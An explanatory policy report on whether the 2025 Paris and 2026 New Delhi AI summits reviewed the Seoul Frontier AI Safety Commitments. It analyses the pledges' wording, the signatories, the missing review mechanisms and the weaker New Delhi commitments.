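# Whether the AI Summits Reviewed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

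## What the developers promised at Seoul, and what a review would involve

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary pledges by companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had agreed to them by then, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The pledges could therefore have been checked at that summit. Whether the French summit, or the New Delhi summit a year later, reviewed them depends partly on the exact wording of the promise and partly on what counts as a review.

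The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and have since been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host changes each time and largely sets the agenda. The summit declarations are non-binding and are not backed by a treaty; Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". The summits have no permanent secretariat, and Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each host government provides its own. In July 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still described this arrangement as ad hoc, although hosts had by then been announced through 2028. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), and the host is again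 running the preparations. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has chosen the motto, planned for costs of nearly six million francs and appointed the former CERN director Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate.

No standing office took over the Seoul commitments when the summit closed. Belfield proposed a permanent secretariat that could, among other things, follow up with the companies. A month before the Paris meeting, an earlier memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, had suggested a secretariat to track commitments from one summit to the next. The memo also gives the arguments against this, which are that the loose format had won the support of heads of government and that too many rules could keep countries away.

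### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, paragraph VI covers accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency to outsiders. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

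Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

Most of the other commitments depend on the thresholds that companies set under paragraph II. A threshold is the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Companies monitor how close a model comes to each threshold, explain how they chose it and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. They may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or something else. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that no universal standard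 of acceptable risk exists, so each developer decides for itself. Two signatories could therefore both honour paragraph II with thresholds that nobody can compare. The text does not define "severe", but ministers who met in Seoul the next day offered two examples: a model that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight.

Under Paragraph III, companies say how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). Paragraph IV covers what happens if those mitigations fall short. Companies set out the process they will follow when a model reaches a threshold, and they continue to develop or deploy it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme,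 they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, described this in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as a threshold beyond which companies "won't release their models". The written pledge goes further than her summary because it also covers development. It is also weaker than it first looks, because each company judges for itself whether the risk stays below the threshold. Some developers later rewrote this promise in their own frameworks.

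Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. Paragraph VI, which mentions only internal accountability, commits them to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so.

In Paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the preceding paragraphs, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold from the public with "trusted actors", such as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* singled out the exception as a limit on the whole promise.

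Paragraph VIII comes closest to addressing review. In it, companies commit to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. A signatory that reported involving no outsiders would therefore arguably have complied.

The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats and tools that help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. These practices have no deadline. The only dated item in the document is the undertaking to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" in time for the summit in France. The signatories undertook to follow the eight paragraphs, and the framework was to demonstrate how they had done so. Under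 this wording, each company shows its compliance through a document it writes itself.

A further clause softens the other commitments by allowing that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" as the science develops, provided the companies announce any changes publicly and give their reasons.

### The signatories

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presented the geographic spread of the sixteen original companies as an achievement, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists them with their home countries. The UK government added the other four to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day.

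| Home country | On the list from 21 May 2024 | On the list from 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

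The second date is when the government published its update, and the companies may have agreed somewhat earlier. If they did not, they had a weekend to meet the deadline, since 7 February was a Friday and the Paris summit opened on the Monday. Alaga and colleagues record that Magic had already published a framework in July 2024, well before it was added to the list, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the end of May 2024. Most of the others had to write a new one to keep the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still published nothing.

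The promise is less clear for a company that trains no frontier models. MLex describes Nvidia as principally a hardware developer. In the text, "models" and "systems" refer only to frontier AI, which might suggest that such a company had nothing to write about, but every organisation on the list undertook to publish a framework. A reviewer would have had to decide whether such a company owed one before counting anyone as late.

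### What the text leaves out

The text does not name a person or body to check whether a company has kept its commitments. It prescribes no form of report, so a framework can be any length, and it sets no consequence for missing a deadline or breaking a promise. Home governments may evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive confidential detail, in each case "as appropriate".

The document closes its definitions with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold so vague that no evidence could show a breach would not meet this standard. The sentence does not specify who would make the assessment or what access they would have.

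The governments did not fill the gap in their own summit documents, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints. In their declaration, leaders of ten countries and the European Union "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the next paragraph they "welcome" a statement on cooperation in safety science, which is a warmer verb in diplomatic language. The next day's ministerial statement, signed by twenty-seven countries and the EU, contains no reference to the company pledges. In it, ministers recognised a growing role in promoting external evaluations of frontier models built in their jurisdictions. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk, aiming to have proposals ready before the French summit. A government could do both without checking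 whether a particular company had published its framework.

There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly cited an April 2024 Politico report that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but that three had yet to provide access. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report on AI risk, welcomed the pledges in the same article but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

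Some official follow-up took place before Paris. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, organised a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. About 100 people from signatory companies and research bodies could attend, by invitation only. The UK government described the event as a forum for exchanging ideas on best practice while developers refined their frameworks. This may well have improved the frameworks, and the format was sensible for a working conference, but it had little in common with an examination of each company's record.

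*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the Seoul commitments together with earlier pledges to the White House and the companies' own policies. It rates their accountability as "failing" because companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. This is a fair reading of the Seoul text. But the text does not forbid an outside check, and a host government needed no company's permission to read published documents and compare them with the promise.

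### What would count as a formal review

A formal review of the Seoul commitments would have four features: an official mandate, a named reviewer, stated criteria and published findings for each company. The mandate would distinguish it from assessments by non-profits and academics, which no government has to respond to. A named reviewer would give the companies someone to answer, and criteria stated in advance would let them dispute a finding on its merits. Findings for each company are needed because a communiqué could welcome general progress even if half the signatories had done nothing.

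No government promised such a review at Seoul, so governments broke no promise by holding a summit without one. The standard is also stricter than anything the companies accepted. It is still useful because summits include many activities that resemble scrutiny, such as panels, progress statements and displays of company documents, and without a fixed test any of these could be mistaken for a review.

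*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a review might work. An outside party would examine whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer might be an accounting firm, a law firm, an organisation that specialises in testing models, or a combination. It could use only public documents and organisation charts, or go on to internal reports, staff interviews and finally the company's technical systems. It could use the framework as written, or first translate it into a list of specific controls and check each one. Disclosure could range from nothing to a detailed public report.

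Such reviews carry risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. A careless review may also create a false sense of security, and smaller developers could be unable to afford a review.

Two signatories, Anthropic and G42, have committed to commissioning reviews of this type. A review that a company orders for itself has no official mandate, so it would not be formal in the sense above, even if the reviewer saw far more than a government reading public documents would. If a host government asked all twenty companies for their frameworks and published a table comparing the replies with stated criteria, that would be a formal review, though a shallow one.

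How deep a review has to go depends on what it covers. A review of publication checks only whether the company published a framework, which Belfield calls the easiest kind of monitoring. A review of adequacy checks whether the framework contains what the company promised in the eight paragraphs. A review of adherence checks whether the company follows its framework.

Homewood and colleagues use "adequacy" in a wider sense than this report does, to ask whether a framework and the way a company implements it are enough to contain the risks. Alaga and colleagues grade something similar, which they call effectiveness. A framework could include every element from the Seoul text and still fail this wider test because it sets its thresholds dangerously high. The narrower sense, whether a framework includes those elements, suits a check on a promise because the text of the promise supplies the criteria.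 The wider sense requires a judgement about the risks themselves, on which experts disagree. The two senses overlap somewhat, since the first of the three Seoul outcomes says that companies "effectively" manage risk, and a strict reviewer could hold companies to that word.

A hypothetical signatory, Larkmoor, posts a twelve-page framework on its website on 3 February 2025. Larkmoor has met the deadline, and anyone can visit the site to confirm that the framework was published.

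Comparing Larkmoor's twelve-page framework with the Seoul text takes an afternoon and requires no access to the company. The framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, sets a threshold for each, and describes tests and safeguards. It falls short on adequacy under paragraphs IV and VIII because it contains no procedure for a model that crosses a threshold and does not specify whether outsiders have any part in the process.

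In June Larkmoor releases a new model. Its framework requires biological-weapons tests before every release. Larkmoor announces that it tested the model, but omits that the tests finished three weeks after the launch. Larkmoor has failed on adherence, and nobody outside the company can tell. To find out, a reviewer would need the dated test records or a candid conversation with the staff who ran the tests.

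If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing at appropriate times", even the internal records would not show whether the company had kept its promise. Real frameworks are vague in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) encountered a similar problem of underspecified wording when scoring sixteen companies on the 2023 pledges. It recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

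Now suppose that in May, before the June launch, Larkmoor had deleted the promise to test before release and posted a paragraph explaining why. The launch would then be consistent with its framework. It is less clear whether it would be consistent with the Seoul commitments. Paragraph I still calls for a risk assessment before deployment, but the clause on evolution allows changes in the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". This could mean that a company may change only how it meets each paragraph, or that it may depart from the paragraphs themselves, so long as the three general outcomes still hold and it explains itself in public. The text supports either reading, and a reviewer would have to choose one before finding Larkmoor in breach.

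## The Paris summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, which met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The companies' safety frameworks were due by then, so this was the first summit at which governments could have compared them with the Seoul commitments. The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said the meeting would be "an opportunity to take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by leading AI companies.

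The organisers put this sentence under "Trusted AI", one of the summit's five work tracks. More than 20 governments, the European Commission, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies took part in that track. A group like that could have reviewed twenty short documents, but the organisers did not name the Seoul commitments or specify who would take stock or what that would produce.

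Others expected the companies at least to present their frameworks. When the UK government announced the commitments in May 2024, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the signatory Inflection AI, said his company looked forward to discussing its framework alongside other companies at the French summit. A month before Paris, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, urged governments to make the summits "the definitive global forum" for tracking the commitments. It called for more companies to join, especially from China, and for companies to update the participants on their frameworks. Companies would still have described their own work, but regularly and in front of governments and competitors.

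By the end of January, there was little sign on the agenda of a check of the company frameworks. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) listed the results that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, expected from Paris: a foundation to give developing countries open-source AI tools, a set of 35 "convergence challenges" to showcase uses of AI, an agreement on AI's environmental impact, and the presentation of the first *International AI Safety Report*. The list did not include a check of the frameworks.

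### What the leaders' statement says

The summit's main political document is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The version on the Prime Minister of Canada's website has six numbered points and lists 60 countries and organisations as signatories. Other counts are slightly higher, perhaps because some governments signed late. The statement mentions the company pledges once, in paragraph 5, where leaders commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and add, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

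In diplomatic drafting, "noting" something means recording that it exists, without approving or criticising it. A government that "welcomes" a pledge expresses approval, and one that "endorses" it lends its own authority to the content. A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries, calls "noted" a term that "falls just short of ignoring and far from endorsing". Its author chose this description despite supporting the summit's turn away from long-term AI risks.

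The choice of the verb "note" for the commitments appears deliberate, since two French versions of the statement keep it. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) "underlines" the role of the earlier summits and "notes" ("nous notons") the commitments. The Canadian French text, Canada Newswire's *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population*, uses the warmer "nous saluons" ("we welcome") for the summits but the same "nous notons" for the commitments.

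The leaders at Seoul had also only "noted" the commitments, on the day the companies made them, so using the same word in Paris did not lower their status. In May 2024 most of the frameworks did not exist, and leaders could do little more than note a promise. By February 2025 the deadline had arrived, and leaders could have recorded how many companies had met it, or at least that there had been a deadline. Paragraph 5 does neither. It also covers the Bletchley and Seoul pledges together, without mentioning safety frameworks.

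An earlier copy shows that this wording was written before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the text as it stood on 7 February, the Friday before the meeting. The number of participating countries is still blank ("XX countries"), but paragraph 5 already has its final wording. After that date, negotiators replaced a sentence in paragraph 4 about mapping existing areas of AI governance, but they left the sentence on company pledges unchanged.

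In paragraph 6, leaders look forward to other events, including a summit in Kigali and the AI for Good Global Summit, "to follow up on our commitments". In context, "our" most naturally refers to what the participants had agreed in Paris. None of those events was given the task of checking the companies.

### The programme and the official outcomes

The published programmes and summaries also mention no review, such as a working session or separate report that the leaders' statement might have left out. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) sets out five themes and three objectives: wide access to safe and independent AI, more environmentally friendly AI, and effective and inclusive global governance. The ministry planned a forum with speakers from governments, business, research and the arts for the first day, and a plenary of heads of state and government for the second.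 It listed no session on the frameworks.

In May 2025 the French Foreign Ministry published a memo on the summit's results, *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). It counts about 60 outcomes, which France grouped under the title "les actions de Paris pour l'IA". The most prominent were Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial 400 million euros, and a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI. The memo describes only a few of the outcomes, so the rest could include a minor item on company pledges. But it would be odd to leave out a published assessment of some of the world's largest technology companies.

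The trade association techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* names four main results, including one on safety, the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts with backing from 30 countries. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and techniques for reducing those risks. It makes no policy recommendations, and its remit did not include checking companies' promises.

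Laura Caroli gives the most direct evidence in *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She writes that many of the companies that made the Seoul commitments had complied, but that none of them presented its framework at the event, and that they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. This is an explicit statement that the presentations Hoffman had looked forward to did not happen, rather than an inference from their absence in a programme or list of outcomes.

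Safety got more discussion at side events than on the main stage. The OECD's calendar for the week includes AI Safety Connect, an invitation-only event on 9 February with a panel on safety at frontier laboratories. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that political momentum had waned in the main hall while side events showed a year's progress in research on managing AI risk. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program* lists one co-organiser's events, which covered subjects such as AI in Africa, children's development, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not safety frameworks.

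Officials may have questioned companies about their frameworks in the week's closed meetings. Such conversations might have been useful, but they would not count as a formal review in this report because nobody published findings.

The summit produced new voluntary promises, such as those on training and workers' privacy in the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, praised the pledge. Companies could therefore make new pledges in Paris without reporting whether they had kept their Seoul commitments.

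Later official reporting also suggests that the summit left no record of which companies had complied. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, relied on a civil society tracker and cited no summit document when it described the companies' performance.

### What officials did between Seoul and Paris

The British government did most of the official work on the frameworks, and its main event was the San Francisco conference of November 2024. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described the conference as a moment for AI companies "to take stock". The French organisers later used the same expression for Paris, but in San Francisco the companies would take stock of their own plans. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the talks would help them see where they could "bolster" those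 plans before the summit.

In the call for submissions reproduced in its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited signatories to present their existing or draft frameworks, or parts of them, for feedback. It arranged most of the other topics by the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text. Under paragraph II, for example, it asked how to validate that a threshold was adequate and who should set one. Under paragraph VIII, it asked what access outside evaluators had to frontier models. With a little editing, these questions could have served as criteria for a review, but AISI put them to participants as open research problems. It also asked what help companies without a framework would need.

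Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had co-hosted the conference, later described it as "an additional checkpoint" at which companies shared detailed updates. "Checkpoint" overstates its role, because no company could fail. The deadline was still more than two months away, companies could bring unfinished drafts, and AISI planned to publish participants' submissions rather than conclusions about them. One advantage of the format was that engineers are more likely to admit in a closed workshop than in an examination that a threshold makes no sense.

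*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by AISI researchers in March, a month after the deadline, summarised current thinking on how to write an effective framework. It covered risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The paper is guidance for companies, and AISI did not use it to grade them. So neither the conference nor the paper produced an official judgement on whether a particular company had kept its promise.

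On 7 February, in the last official act before the summit, the UK government added four signatories to its list. Two were Chinese, which partly met the request by Dennis and colleagues for wider Chinese participation, although the companies they had suggested were Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. The page showed which companies had made the commitments, but a reader would have had to search twenty company websites to find out which had kept them.

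The table sets these activities against the four features of a formal review.

| Feature | AISI conference, November 2024 | UK list, 7 February 2025 | Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official mandate | To discuss and improve frameworks | To record who had agreed | A stated intention to "take stock", assigned to nobody |
| Named reviewer | None | None | None |
| Stated criteria | None, though the agenda followed the Seoul text | None | None published |
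| Findings for each company | None announced | None | None published |

The Paris summit comes closest to having the first feature, because the host government at least announced an intention. The public record contains no evidence of the other three.

### The deadline without a review

Even so, the summit date affected when companies published their frameworks. Four had published in 2023 and 2024, but several large companies waited until the summit was about to begin. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, a week before the opening. Google DeepMind revised its framework the next day, and Amazon published its first on 10 February, the day the summit opened. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 also published theirs that month.

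The longer trend fits this pattern. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in November, says that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by then, more than half of them in 2025. This figure supports a burst before Paris but does not prove it, because it covers most of the year and includes frameworks that companies had only announced. The dates in early February are better evidence, since companies with different products and lawyers would be unlikely to finish the same kind of document within days of one another unless they were working to the same date.

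Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly say that this was a good result for a promise with no enforcement. A published framework gives outsiders something to criticise and gives the company's own staff something to cite when they object to a launch. Governments got these frameworks by setting a date and inviting the companies to a prominent meeting. They may also have had reason to avoid public grading, since chief executives who expected a reprimand might not have attended. Dennis and colleagues warned that demanding too much too quickly could undermine participation, particularly while a new administration was taking office in Washington.

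There are two reasons not to give the deadline too much credit. First, it may have changed when companies published more than whether they did. Some were probably going to write a framework anyway, since the European Union was then drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and RUSI noted that the code's first drafts already contained promising risk-management procedures for frontier AI. Second, the deadline only pressed companies to publish. A company could meet it with a thorough document or a thin one, and no official was going to point out the difference.

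Some signatories missed the deadline. Mistral AI, the only French signatory, had published no framework when the summit opened in Paris, its home city. The French organisers' press kit for the AI Action Summit had listed the company among the "world's top champions" in AI. An honest review would have had to report that the host country's best-known AI company had not published a framework. No published evidence supports the suspicion that the hosts avoided a review to spare Mistral AI, which was far from the only company to miss the deadline.

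### Explanations for the missing review

None of the accounts of the summit quotes a French official explaining why the promised stocktaking produced no public result. Commentators have offered explanations, some stronger than others.

The most common explanation is that France wanted a different kind of meeting. CSIS describes a shift from safety to AI adoption, visible in the name change from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present France as a place to invest, and announced more than 109 billion euros in investment commitments. The French Foreign Ministry wrote that France had tried to widen the discussion of AI beyond risks. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, wanted to "move to concrete actions", according to CFG, a European think tank that had recommended international risk thresholds for AI.

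Opinions differed on whether this was a loss. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald complained that one "had to squint" to find anything about safety in the 799-word statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute asked countries not to sign the statement. The commentary from eTrade for all argues instead that Paris rightly moved attention from speculative dangers to jobs, market concentration and the public good. A government that held this view would have had little reason to spend summit time on frameworks for severe risks.

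The French agenda explains why the frameworks had no place on the main stage, but it explains less convincingly why there was no check at all. Safety remained part of the Trust track, where the organisers themselves had put the stocktaking. Two or three officials could have spent a weekend compiling a table of which companies had published frameworks, without needing a plenary session or consensus among a hundred countries.

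The American and British refusals to sign the statement do even less to explain why it included no review of company promises. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the British government cited the "national interest" and that Washington gave no official reason. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerns a review of company promises, and the refusals cannot have removed one from the text because the draft of 7 February contained none.

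The politics behind the American refusal may still have mattered. Eleven of the twenty signatories to the commitments have their headquarters in the United States, and the other nine come from countries that signed the statement. A serious review would therefore have depended heavily on the only home government that did not sign. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance argued that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, one should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. An administration with that view was unlikely to press its own companies for fuller frameworks, but France could still have read what they had published.

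The lack of a standing body is probably a stronger explanation than the refusals, since nobody was responsible for carrying unfinished business from Seoul to Paris. The French organisers acknowledged the wider problem in the AI Action Summit press kit, writing that AI companies face strict demands on paper but loose accountability in practice because of "the lack of competent control institutions". Dennis and colleagues had also called for clearer structures, including a regular schedule and a more transparent way of choosing hosts.

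AISI was the nearest substitute. It had technical staff, knew the Seoul text well, and had spent two days discussing frameworks with the companies. But it answered to British ministers, who were no longer hosting the summits. Britain was also not the home government of any signatory, so the Seoul text gave AISI no special claim to the confidential details that companies were supposed to share with their own governments.

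The Seoul text also made a review harder by setting the summit itself as the deadline. Amazon's framework appeared on the opening day, three days after the statement had reached European delegations in nearly final form. Officials could have counted the frameworks by then, but not assessed their content carefully. A December deadline would have given a reviewer two months to read the frameworks and question the companies before leaders met.

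## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks had passed a year earlier, so there had been time to examine them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one. Officials in New Delhi could have used that list to check which companies had published, then spent the rest of the week assessing whether the frameworks were adequate, but the summit's published documents contain no sign that anyone did.

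### The declaration

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven short parts, on subjects such as skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 92 countries in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The counts may differ because a few governments signed late.

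The text does not mention the Seoul commitments, safety frameworks, frontier AI or any earlier AI summit. Leaders in Paris had at least noted the company pledges. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), contrasts the omission of frontier AI and its risks with the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul.

Singh and colleagues found no references to AI safety in the New Delhi summit's main document, compared with 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul and 6 at Paris. A word count is a crude measure, since the six references in Paris did not lead to a check on any company, but the decline is clear.

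The passage most relevant to the Seoul commitments is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The participants recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The Seoul commitments are voluntary measures of this kind, but so is any company's code of conduct. The passage does not name any company or set a date.

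This omission is more striking because, for the first time since the companies made their promises, all of their home governments had endorsed the same summit document. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France. Those governments could have used it to ask for the missing frameworks.

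Such wide agreement probably required concessions. DGA Group, a consultancy, reports in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that the word "inclusivity" disappeared from the final text although Prime Minister Narendra Modi had made it a central theme of his address. DGA Group suspects external pressure but does not say from whom. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, said that his government opposed any international mandate to govern AI.

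Washington might still have accepted a sentence about the Seoul commitments. Brookings, an American think tank, points out that the declaration repeatedly describes its initiatives as "voluntary" and "non-binding", and suggests that the American endorsement may show some openness to cooperation on those terms. That description also fits the Seoul commitments. But if negotiators could not keep "safety" in the name of a software repository, a reference to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments might also have met resistance. The published accounts do not mention anyone proposing one.

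### New pledges from the companies

The summit produced new company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced them on 19 February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" but read out four, the last two of which repeat the second with a different emphasis.

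Under the first pledge, companies publish anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use their AI systems. A developer might report how much of its traffic from a given country concerns programming or schoolwork. Governments could use such figures to plan for changes in jobs and skills.

The second pledge is to strengthen the evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, explain why this is harder than translation. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A health benchmark written for Western users and translated for India may omit the questions Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common there. The researchers call the pledge "a massive step forward"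 but fear it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies and the results to be published regularly.

This second pledge may overlap slightly with the Seoul commitments. DGA Group describes it as extending safety testing to more languages, which would fit the duty in paragraph I to assess how well safeguards work. Other accounts, including one by Singh and colleagues, describe its aim as making models more reliable and accessible. The pledge does not specifically concern severe risks under either description.

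Accounts differ on how many companies joined. *The Big Picture* (2026), by The Asia Group, another consultancy, lists eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage, and Singh and colleagues give a total of thirteen. The seven foreign companies had all signed the Seoul commitments and appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks, so a question about the Paris deadline would have posed little risk to them. None of the eight signatories without a framework is among the eleven.

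| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | New Delhi commitments, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, for the safety framework | The next summit, for the insights on use |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own and promises to stop if it cannot keep risk below them | None |
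| Means of checking | No reviewer or form of report | No reviewer, but companies are expected to report progress through existing channels |

The New Delhi commitments go further only in the last row. The Asia Group reports that companies should describe their progress through established systems such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which began as an initiative of the G7 group of large economies. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, companies can submit reports at any time, and the OECD publishes them. Readers can therefore find the reports in one place, unlike the Seoul frameworks. But companies write these reports themselves, and a Brookings analysis found that the format made submissions hard to compare and recommended stronger verification.

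IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat from Seoul, which is a fair description of what the host government asked of companies, since a developer could fulfil both New Delhi pledges without assessing any severe risks. But the new pledges did not cancel the Seoul commitments, which have no expiry date, so a company that joined in New Delhi still had to keep any promises it had made in 2024. Anthropic joined the new commitments and rewrote its safety framework in the same month, and nobody at the summit was assigned to check whether the new version still met the company's Seoul promise.

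### The working group and the side events

The "Safe and Trusted AI" working group, one of seven at the summit, was a more natural place to check the frameworks. Its title kept the word that the declaration dropped. Singh and colleagues describe the group's aims as transparency, reliability and public trust in AI systems, along with responsible innovation and fair sharing of the benefits.

The group's main proposal was the AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to help countries in the Global South test, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The declaration included it under a new name, the Trusted AI Commons, as a voluntary platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note. Shortly after the summit, DGA Group wrote that the platform had not yet launched publicly. Apart from the platform's adoption, the consultancy saw no concrete progress on the standards and evaluations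 that earlier summits had discussed.

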